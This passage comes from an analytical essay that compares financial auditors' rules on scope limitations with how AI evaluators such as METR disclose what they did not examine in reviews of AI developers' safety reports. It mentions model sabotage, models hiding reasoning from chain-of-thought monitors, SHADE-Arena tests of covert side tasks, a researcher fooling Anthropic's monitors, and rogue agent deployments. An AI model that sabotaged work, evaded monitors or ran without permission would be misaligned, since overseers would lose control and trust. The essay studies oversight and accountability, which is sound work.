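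3. If the other evidence is good enough, the auditor does not modify the opinion.
4. If it isn't, and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. This would probably be the outcome at 15%.
5. If the possible effects are pervasive, as they probably would be at 70%, the auditor withdraws from the audit. If the law forbids withdrawal or it isn't practical, the auditor disclaims an opinion.

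An auditor who has nearly finished may complete as much of the work as possible, issue the disclaimer and then withdraw. Withdrawing without a disclaimer could help management by keeping the problem unpublished. The standard reduces this risk by requiring the auditor to tell the board, before withdrawing, about any errors that would have led to a modified opinion. In Ireland, auditors who leave must also generally notify the regulator within a month and give a reason.

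The rules on scope limitations only help when the auditor knows that evidence is missing. One of the standard's examples of a limit imposed by management is a refusal to let the auditor ask an outsider to confirm a balance. If Parmalat's managers had openly refused to let the auditors write to Bank of America, the auditors would have had to follow these steps. A forged confirmation was more useful to the company because it left the auditors with a document in their files and no apparent limitation to report.

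These steps also give the auditor some bargaining power. Management knows from the start that the auditor will tell the board about a refusal and then probably disclose it in the published report, so management may well comply with the first request. AI developers can also withhold records from an evaluator, but no standard specifies what must happen next.

### Engagements that auditors should refuse

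Sometimes management or the board proposes the restriction before the auditor has taken the job. Under another standard, ISA 210, the auditor must then refuse the audit if they believe the restriction will lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires them to accept the audit. The version issued by the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, and IAASA's *ISA 210* (2026) both include this rule.

Accepting such a job can do harm even if the auditor discloses the limit. The client would be paying for an audit that could not produce an opinion, but could still say that it had hired a respectable firm. The auditor would also lose the bargaining power just described, because threatening a disclaimer is pointless once both sides have agreed to terms that guarantee one.

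However, the rule doesn't forbid an engagement in which the limit would probably lead only to a qualified opinion, so a client can still keep the auditor away from a moderately important part of the business from the outset.

Auditors can have a reason to describe a scope limitation as something else. ISCA's *Qualification of Audit Opinion*, a training case from Singapore's professional body for accountants, concerns a family company that refuses to pay for a valuation of its property. The previous auditor had issued a qualified opinion, saying the company had broken an accounting standard. The new audit partner thinks the problem was a lack of evidence, and suspects that the previous firm avoided the term "limitation of scope" because using it might have meant giving up the client.

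The directors then refuse the valuation for a second year. The partner's boss, who took years to win the client, suggests copying the previous firm's wording. ISCA advises the partner to try to persuade the directors or find other evidence and, if neither works, to issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, whichever the facts require. The case is fictional, but the pressure is believable. A reviewer who describes a gap honestly may lose future work, and one who depends on the client's fees has to resist that pressure every year.

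### The American rule on company filings

A modified opinion does not punish anyone by itself. What happens next depends on who needs the report and whether they will accept it.

Companies that sell shares to the American public must file audited accounts with the SEC. Its staff normally reject an opinion qualified for a scope limitation because, according to the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, the auditor was unable to perform all the procedures that professional standards require. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), the staff treat the required audit as not having happened. They also reject disclaimers and adverse opinions.

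The annual report then counts as late, even if it arrived on time. This can stop the company from using a shorter form to register new securities and can affect its employee share plans. The SEC can grant a waiver, but according to the manual, staff will rarely accept a qualified report.

For the company in the example, a qualified opinion at 15% would therefore be almost as useless as a disclaimer at 70%. An auditor who missed the stock count must get satisfactory evidence in another way, and the report must not imply any limit on the work. The company has to find the records, arrange another count or pay for more testing until the auditor is satisfied.

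This is probably the most effective part of the system, because it makes the company want the gap closed. The drawback is that the auditor can't tell investors about a moderate gap and let them decide how much it matters, because the only acceptable report is one without a gap. An auditor with slightly weak evidence must either cause serious trouble for the client or decide that the evidence is good enough, and some will be tempted to do the second. The international rules allow more candour but put less pressure on the company.

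An AI evaluator can report a serious scope limitation without affecting a release at all, because the developer doesn't need a clean outside review.

### Nine failed audits at the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department shows what can happen when a disclaimer has few consequences. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, reports that the department has had a full audit every year since the 2018 financial year and that its inspector general issued a disclaimer each year from 2018 to 2025. The 2025 audit covered about $4.6 trillion in assets, according to the inspector general's office (DoW OIG).

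The Pentagon failed its audit for the ninth year running in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) reports that 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 the year before, and that the 14 hold 56% of its assets and 86% of its liabilities. The department puts the share of liabilities at over 90%. Its totals include opinions that it doesn't expect until January and February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026).

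A private auditor might have refused this work because another disclaimer was predictable. But Congress requires the audit, so the inspector general has to carry it out each year and report the same result.

The audits have been useful despite the disclaimers. Between 2019 and 2023, parts of the department reported finding more than $16 billion in assets and stock they had not been tracking. GAO estimates that the department avoided at least $5.5 billion in improper payments from 2020 to June 2023 by using a data system more, and counts this among the benefits of the audits and the fixes that followed. The Marine Corps received its first clean opinion for 2023 and has received one each year since.

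These benefits came mostly from the detailed work behind the opinion. Auditors give each unit a list of specific faults to fix, such as weak computer controls or incomplete property records. With a disclaimer alone, the department would have learned only that its records were inadequate, which it already knew.

The most serious problems have barely changed. In 2024, the inspector general identified 17 weaknesses that kept auditors from doing enough work to reach a conclusion. One was the department's failure to account properly for stock in the F-35 fighter programme, its largest purchase ever. By the 2025 audit, the department had resolved one of the 17. Auditors closed about a third of their open findings that year, but they issued or reissued 2,473, compared with 2,595 in 2018. Some of the later findings were new, so these totals understate how much the department has fixed, but they are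 not evidence that the work is nearly done.

The sanctions Khan describes are mild. A House subcommittee gave the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps an "F" for their progress on weaknesses and findings, and GAO has kept the department's financial management on its high-risk list since 1995. Meanwhile, the president asked Congress to give the department $1.5 trillion for 2027, 44% more than in 2026. Congress could withhold money until the records improve, but few legislators would want to underfund the armed forces because of poor bookkeeping.

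Congress, however, requires the department to have a clean opinion by the end of 2028. In early 2026, the department adopted a new approach to meet that deadline. It will concentrate on finding evidence for the largest balances, by testing big samples by hand and using AI tools to match records, instead of first repairing the systems that produce unreliable figures. The Marine Corps got a clean opinion in much the same way. Its auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets.

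The department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that passing is "ultimately a time problem". Khan welcomes the effort, but warns that the department would put off repairing key controls for at least two years and that the pressure to pass could tempt people to cut corners. A clean opinion obtained this way could be correct about the balances on one date while managers continued to make decisions from poor records for the rest of the year.

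The department also plans to replace its 25 separate opinions with eight. For example, the Army's working capital fund, which received a disclaimer for 2025, will no longer publish its own accounts from 2027. This should save work, but outsiders will find it harder to see which unit is causing problems. Setting a deadline for the opinion gives the department a strong reason to improve the opinion, but a weaker reason to fix the accounts that the opinion is supposed to assess.

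### How investors and lenders respond

It is hard to tell how much investors care about a scope limitation. In the United States, the SEC's rule usually makes listed companies fix the problem before they file, so there are few cases to study. When a company does receive a qualified opinion, a fall in its share price is hard to interpret, because companies with missing records often have other troubles and investors may learn of both at about the same time.

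Some evidence comes from audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts reliable. American auditors give a separate opinion on these controls. Compliance Week quotes a disclaimer that Grant Thornton issued on the controls of Pre-Paid Legal Services at the end of 2004, because management had not completed its own assessment. Another Compliance Week headline said the Nasdaq stock exchange had threatened a delisting over a disclaimer. But an exchange is a gatekeeper, and ordinary investors may react differently.

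Lenders can ignore a disclaimer when they are relying on something other than the accounts. GAO has been unable to give an opinion on the US government's consolidated accounts since 1997, partly because it can't rely on the Defense Department's figures. Investors have kept lending the government trillions of dollars, presumably because they trust its power to raise taxes and care little about the state of its records.

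A bank lending to a medium-sized company relies heavily on the company's accounts. The loan agreement can require audited accounts with a clean opinion every year. If the auditor then qualified its opinion because stock had not been counted, the borrower would be in breach, and the bank could demand better terms or its money back.

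## What AI evaluators say they did not examine

ISA 705 sets out how auditors should report missing evidence. AI evaluators have no equivalent, so they decide for themselves which limits to disclose and how prominently. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, beginning in October 2025, show how the practice has developed.

### The pilot sabotage review of October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the full report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It could also ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, what it had seen when testing an early version of the model.

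METR relied on a good deal of information from Anthropic that it could not fully verify. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR published the assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview when it wrote the review. That employee's account broadly matched the answers. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability.

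Monitors look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first indicated to METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. METR caught the possible error only because it asked a second time, for details. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR acknowledged publicly that it had assumed good faith on many claims, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

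The review was also limited to sabotage. According to a footnote, Anthropic's report did not aim to cover other harms, such as helping novices make biological weapons. METR disclosed all these limits, but it put most of them in footnotes and an appendix. The executive summary does not mention the single interview or the unverified estimates.

### The Opus 4.6 review of March 2026

METR again worked partly from private material in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. This time it also labelled where a private answer from Anthropic had led it to soften or drop a criticism.

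One of METR's criticisms concerned an automated scan that Anthropic had run to find training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first thought the report included far too little about the results. Anthropic then sent more information, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had given those tasks a basic check, and the tasks seemed no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its criticism from significant to minor. Readers can tell that METR relied on Anthropic's account of the evidence, which they can't see themselves.

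In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that there had been problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than its published score suggested, which was mildly reassuring. But METR also thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

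METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it shared privately. It had not yet tested whether Opus 4.6 could evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off, and instead extrapolated from preliminary results on Opus 4.5. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

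METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's report, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of Anthropic's revision in response. The second review has two fewer significant criticisms and six fewer minor ones. In its summary, METR (2026) recommends the first review because it covers the report as originally received. This is good advice, since the second review alone would make Anthropic's original work look better than it was.

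### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found Anthropic's case inadequate but agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026).

Most of the criticism concerned the survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even if everyone had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

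The result was not unanimous at first. Three people said the model could likely be made into such a replacement, and two said this was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, but apparently not the eleven who gave the reassuring answer. Following up only with the five could reduce the number of worrying answers but could hardly increase it. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

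Four of the five then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate, because fifteen people had given the reassuring answer and one had not answered directly. In its March review, METR had written that all five changed their answers, and it corrected the count only after Anthropic sent more information about the survey.

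METR had smaller complaints about the survey's wording. The title named the threshold, and the opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which might have led people to give lower estimates. After running its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people judge such effects well.

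A better survey would have fixed only part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out the full automation of research, but METR pointed out that partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up dramatically. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. METR also did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

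METR agreed with the rating because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it could. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. Much of the outside evidence appeared after Anthropic released the model, so a developer can't count on having similar evidence when it decides whether to release the next one.

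None of the standard audit opinions fits this result. An auditor can use any good evidence to decide whether the accounts are right, so an auditor in METR's position would have given a clean opinion, and readers would not have learned that Anthropic's own case was weak. A qualified opinion would have implied doubt about the rating itself, and a disclaimer would have been false because METR did reach a conclusion. The closest match is the separate American opinion on internal controls, which a company can fail even when its accounts pass, but that opinion concerns procedures, and METR was judging an argument.

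Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a more basic reason why audit terms fit badly. AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Until that changes, a single overall verdict will hide too much. METR's format is better suited to the problem because METR lists the developer's main claims and separately rates the reasoning, the information provided and its own agreement. On the main claim about automated research, METR found significant problems with the reasoning but still marked its view as "Agree".

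### The Frontier Risk Report on four developers

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise in which each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concerns the danger of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it very hard to find or shut down.

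METR's assessment covered only agents used inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March. It did not test whether customers could misuse public products to make weapons. METR also had much better evidence about monitoring at Anthropic than at the other three companies, because one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR hoped to arrange similar work at other companies, but for this report it relied on what those companies told it about their monitoring.

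Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest monitoring had then withdrawn, METR could have published much the same report about the other four, and readers would not have known that the sample was biased. There is no evidence that this happened, but a silent withdrawal would not be visible to readers. METR could remove the problem by announcing the participants at the start.

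METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It listed this among the effects of needing good working relationships with the companies, along with its efforts to avoid inviting comparisons between them. Careful editors routinely cut such claims too, but the omissions would bias the report if METR kept equally weak claims that were flattering, and readers can't check whether it did.

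Unlike in some earlier reviews, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, states that METR's access let it reach its conclusion without the caveats that previous projects needed. This may be fair for the technical evidence, but METR warns in its own summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", which is a large caveat about the process.

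### Proposed standards and legal requirements

METR's disclosures compare well with earlier practice. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside organisations. It scored only disclosure, so a report with no independent review could still get full marks for that item if it openly justified the omission. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. METR wrote three of the 20, and only one of those gave any information about access.

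Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card, a standard section for any evaluation report. It would state who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. It would also give the evaluators' justifications, assumptions and limitations. Evaluators could easily provide much of this because they already know details such as how long they had and who paid them.

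A narrower standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers how developers report tests for chemical and biological dangers. A report earns one point for each requirement it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise. Outside specialists reviewed the standard, which builds on an earlier checklist of common shortcomings. A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025 to find details that would help readers interpret the results. STREAM should make it easier to judge the tests a developer describes, but a developer could still score well on those tests while leaving another danger untested.

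California's SB 53 requires less detail about outside reviews. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A sentence or two could satisfy the last requirement. The developer may redact the document to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

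The EU Code requires more, though mainly for the regulator's benefit. Companies that sign it must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. They must give the Commission's AI Office any available reports from those evaluators, or explain why they used none. The public gets only a summary of the company's own report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Both sets of rules apply to the developer, and neither requires the evaluator to list what it didn't examine.

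METR has recently begun to state the limits of its reviews nearer the start. In September, METR (2026) stated early in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not assessed the model's alignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with a note on scope and access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

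### A model "not examined" statement

The coverage map for the imaginary release described earlier shows what Evaluator A tested and what it left out. With a few more invented details, its statement could read:

> We spent ten working days testing whether the 1 March version of the model can attack computer networks. We did not examine biological weapons, or whether the safety filters run on every platform. We read the developer's evidence on sabotage and automated research but ran no tests. On 3 March we asked for the filter logs from the contractor platforms. The developer refused, citing staff time. If the filters are off there, contractors could get help with hacking, and our conclusion that this risk is low would no longer hold. Before release, Tomas Berg, the developer's head of security, must arrange a test or explain why there wasn't one.

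Statements about what evaluators did not examine could easily become boilerplate. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, 18 acknowledged some limitations, but only eight did so comprehensively. Evaluators have a reason to stay vague, since a broad warning that testing can't find everything protects them from blame and offends no one. An evaluator that reports a refused request may also strain the relationship it depends on for access.

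The best protection against boilerplate is to require details that fit only one review. Evaluator A's statement gives a date, a refused request, and the conclusion that would fail if the gap mattered, so nobody could paste it into a review of another model. Requiring every evaluator to answer a fixed question about refused requests, for every developer, would also make candour less awkward. The statement should cover only gaps that could change a conclusion, since a list of fifty would make the few that matter hard to find. Some evaluators would still write empty answers, which the lead reviewer should send back.

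A stronger objection is that stating what was not examined could help attackers. If a reviewer had announced in February 2026 that nobody had checked Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the biological filters were off, any malicious contractor would have known where to try. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that one reason the company doesn't publish everything about its safety work is that some of the information would be useful to malicious actors. Models might also learn from such statements. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version of its August Risk Report to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

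But many gaps are of no use to an attacker. For example, it wouldn't help an attacker to know that a staff survey had too few answer options, or that METR hadn't reviewed two sections of a report. The evaluator needs to withhold only the gaps that point to a possible weakness in a safeguard, such as the unchecked filters in the example. It could give the full statement to the developer's board and a testing institute straight away. In the public version, it would say that it had withheld one gap in the safeguards, and state who had received the details and when it would publish them.

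Security researchers often handle software flaws similarly, giving the company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. A 30-day deadline, for example, would give Berg time to check the filters and would stop the developer from using security as a permanent excuse to keep the gap secret.

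## Redaction, veto and attestation terms between developers and evaluators

Evaluator A's imaginary statement included the fact that the developer had refused to hand over the filter logs, citing staff time. Whether readers would see that sentence depends on the contract that Evaluator A signed before starting work. A developer with a veto could hold back the whole report until the sentence was gone. A developer with only a redaction right could remove the sentence as confidential, and the rest of the statement would look complete. If the contract also let the evaluator disclose redactions, readers would know that something was missing.

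A redaction can prevent an evaluator from showing readers why it reached its conclusion, even if it saw all the evidence it needed. This differs from a scope limitation in audit, where the auditor never gets the evidence.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's early terms varied by project. In some reviews, the company had to approve METR's text, which amounts to a veto. The four developers in METR's spring 2026 report had no such right, and METR stated in the report that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

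A developer can also keep evidence private without redacting anything. In its May review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

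On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

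OpenAI followed a month later with agreements with four assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

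| | METR's reviews before October 2026 | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Varied; often private documents and written answers | Employee-like, for six people | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Power to stop publication | Company approval in some reviews | No veto | No general veto; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Varied | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can require it for confidential information |
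| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | METR marked where private evidence affected its view | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but also says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

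Both pilots have fairly narrow scopes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team is asking whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

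By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing over how much the agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the question about internal use would be very hard to answer. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes outside researchers who think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

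Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions publicly, and considers that right essential to the pilot. The dispute supports that view, because without the right Apollo might have had to publish a report on one part of one model's training and let readers assume it had never wanted to examine anything else.

### What evaluators can use from conversations with staff

OpenAI's terms also restrict how assessors use what employees tell them. Apollo can treat a fact from a staff conversation as established only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo proves it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a fact, Apollo may report the refusal.

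Requiring a formal attestation has some advantages. It puts the company on record, whereas an individual employee can misremember something or know only some of the facts. In 2025, Anthropic changed its answer about training pressure on its model's written reasoning only after METR asked for details. A requirement to attest might have prompted the more careful check the first time.

However, the rule most restricts the information that an evaluator most needs from staff. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs no longer exist and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can't present this as a fact. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but readers may not learn enough to know whether it mattered. An attestation is also only the company's own word. Auditing standards don't let auditors treat similar written statements from management as sufficient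 evidence by themselves.

Staff must also be willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

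The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the details of what the researchers shared aren't public. A company must be able to punish real leaks, and employees can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. But whoever is right, colleagues can become more cautious. If they aren't sure what they may tell METR, the safest choice is to tell it very little, and an evaluator can't include information in its scope statement that nobody gave it. An agreement could reduce this problem by listing in advance what staff may discuss and protecting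 anyone who stays within the list.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR could put far less effort into its ten-day review of Claude Mythos 5.1.

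METR interviewed about 15 employees and read internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic could decline individual requests (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

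The confidence interval leaves out some important uncertainty. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, and other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 2.9 down to 1.1, at which there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. People can finish their own tasks much faster while the company still waits for the same training runs.

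METR's judgement also rested on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions on risk. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

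METR made good use of its right to disclose the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (the contribution of better training methods) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could therefore tell readers that it had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it couldn't show them the supporting analysis. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the withheld information.

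The table can't make up for the missing evidence, but without it readers might have made the more serious mistake of assuming that the benchmark index was METR's best evidence and dismissing the conclusion because the index was uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as implying that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, which may be right, but readers can't check it.

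Anthropic also narrowed the review midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. In a financial audit, this would be a scope limitation imposed by management, and the auditor would have to consider its effect on the opinion. METR disclosed the change, so at least nobody should assume that it checked the split.

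### What Anthropic published and what METR read

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably compared with working without AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

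The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

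Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it would be unfair to call it false, but it omitted the two facts a reader would most want: how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

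The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy uses 2 as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet it, the company must observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

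Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR, but she took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, so she had much the same evidence as everyone else.

The three comparisons use different baselines, so a firm answer is difficult. Anthropic's August statement compared research with and without AI, METR compared recent progress with an average since March 2024, and the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If so, progress at twice METR's baseline could still be less than twice the policy's. Readers of the public report can't work this out without the internal figures.

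### When Anthropic's policy makes outside review compulsory

A full external review is required only when a model has crossed the threshold and the Risk Report is significantly redacted. The reviewers then see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

Both conditions depend first on Anthropic's judgement. Its executives approve the assessment of the model. The company also makes the redactions and interprets the policy, so it in effect decides whether its own redactions are significant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on this, because it can ask for a review whatever the executives decide.

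In the August report, for example, a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" would have concluded that no review was due, but the evidence that the threshold might already have been crossed was in the private version. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR that version anyway, and METR's criticism became public. But METR's review appeared almost twelve weeks after the Risk Report, and a less open company could have followed the same rules without inviting an outside reviewer.

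A better rule would let someone outside the company decide whether the redactions are significant. The Trust could do this, or an outside reviewer could read both versions and judge whether a careful reader of the public version could reach a materially different conclusion. The rule would also require review whenever the company thought the private estimate might have crossed the threshold.

### The arguments over secrecy

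Anthropic's case for the redactions is stronger than an appeal to trade secrets alone. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a list of what speeds it up could increase the danger. Competitors could presumably use estimates of algorithmic progress and analyses of bottlenecks to decide where to invest.

The right to redact may also be a condition of access. METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented, and a company that had to publish everything evaluators saw would probably show evaluators much less. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if they are necessary to get the report.

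Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa describes him as the current Responsible Scaling Officer, which would mean he has taken the post back from Jared Kaplan.

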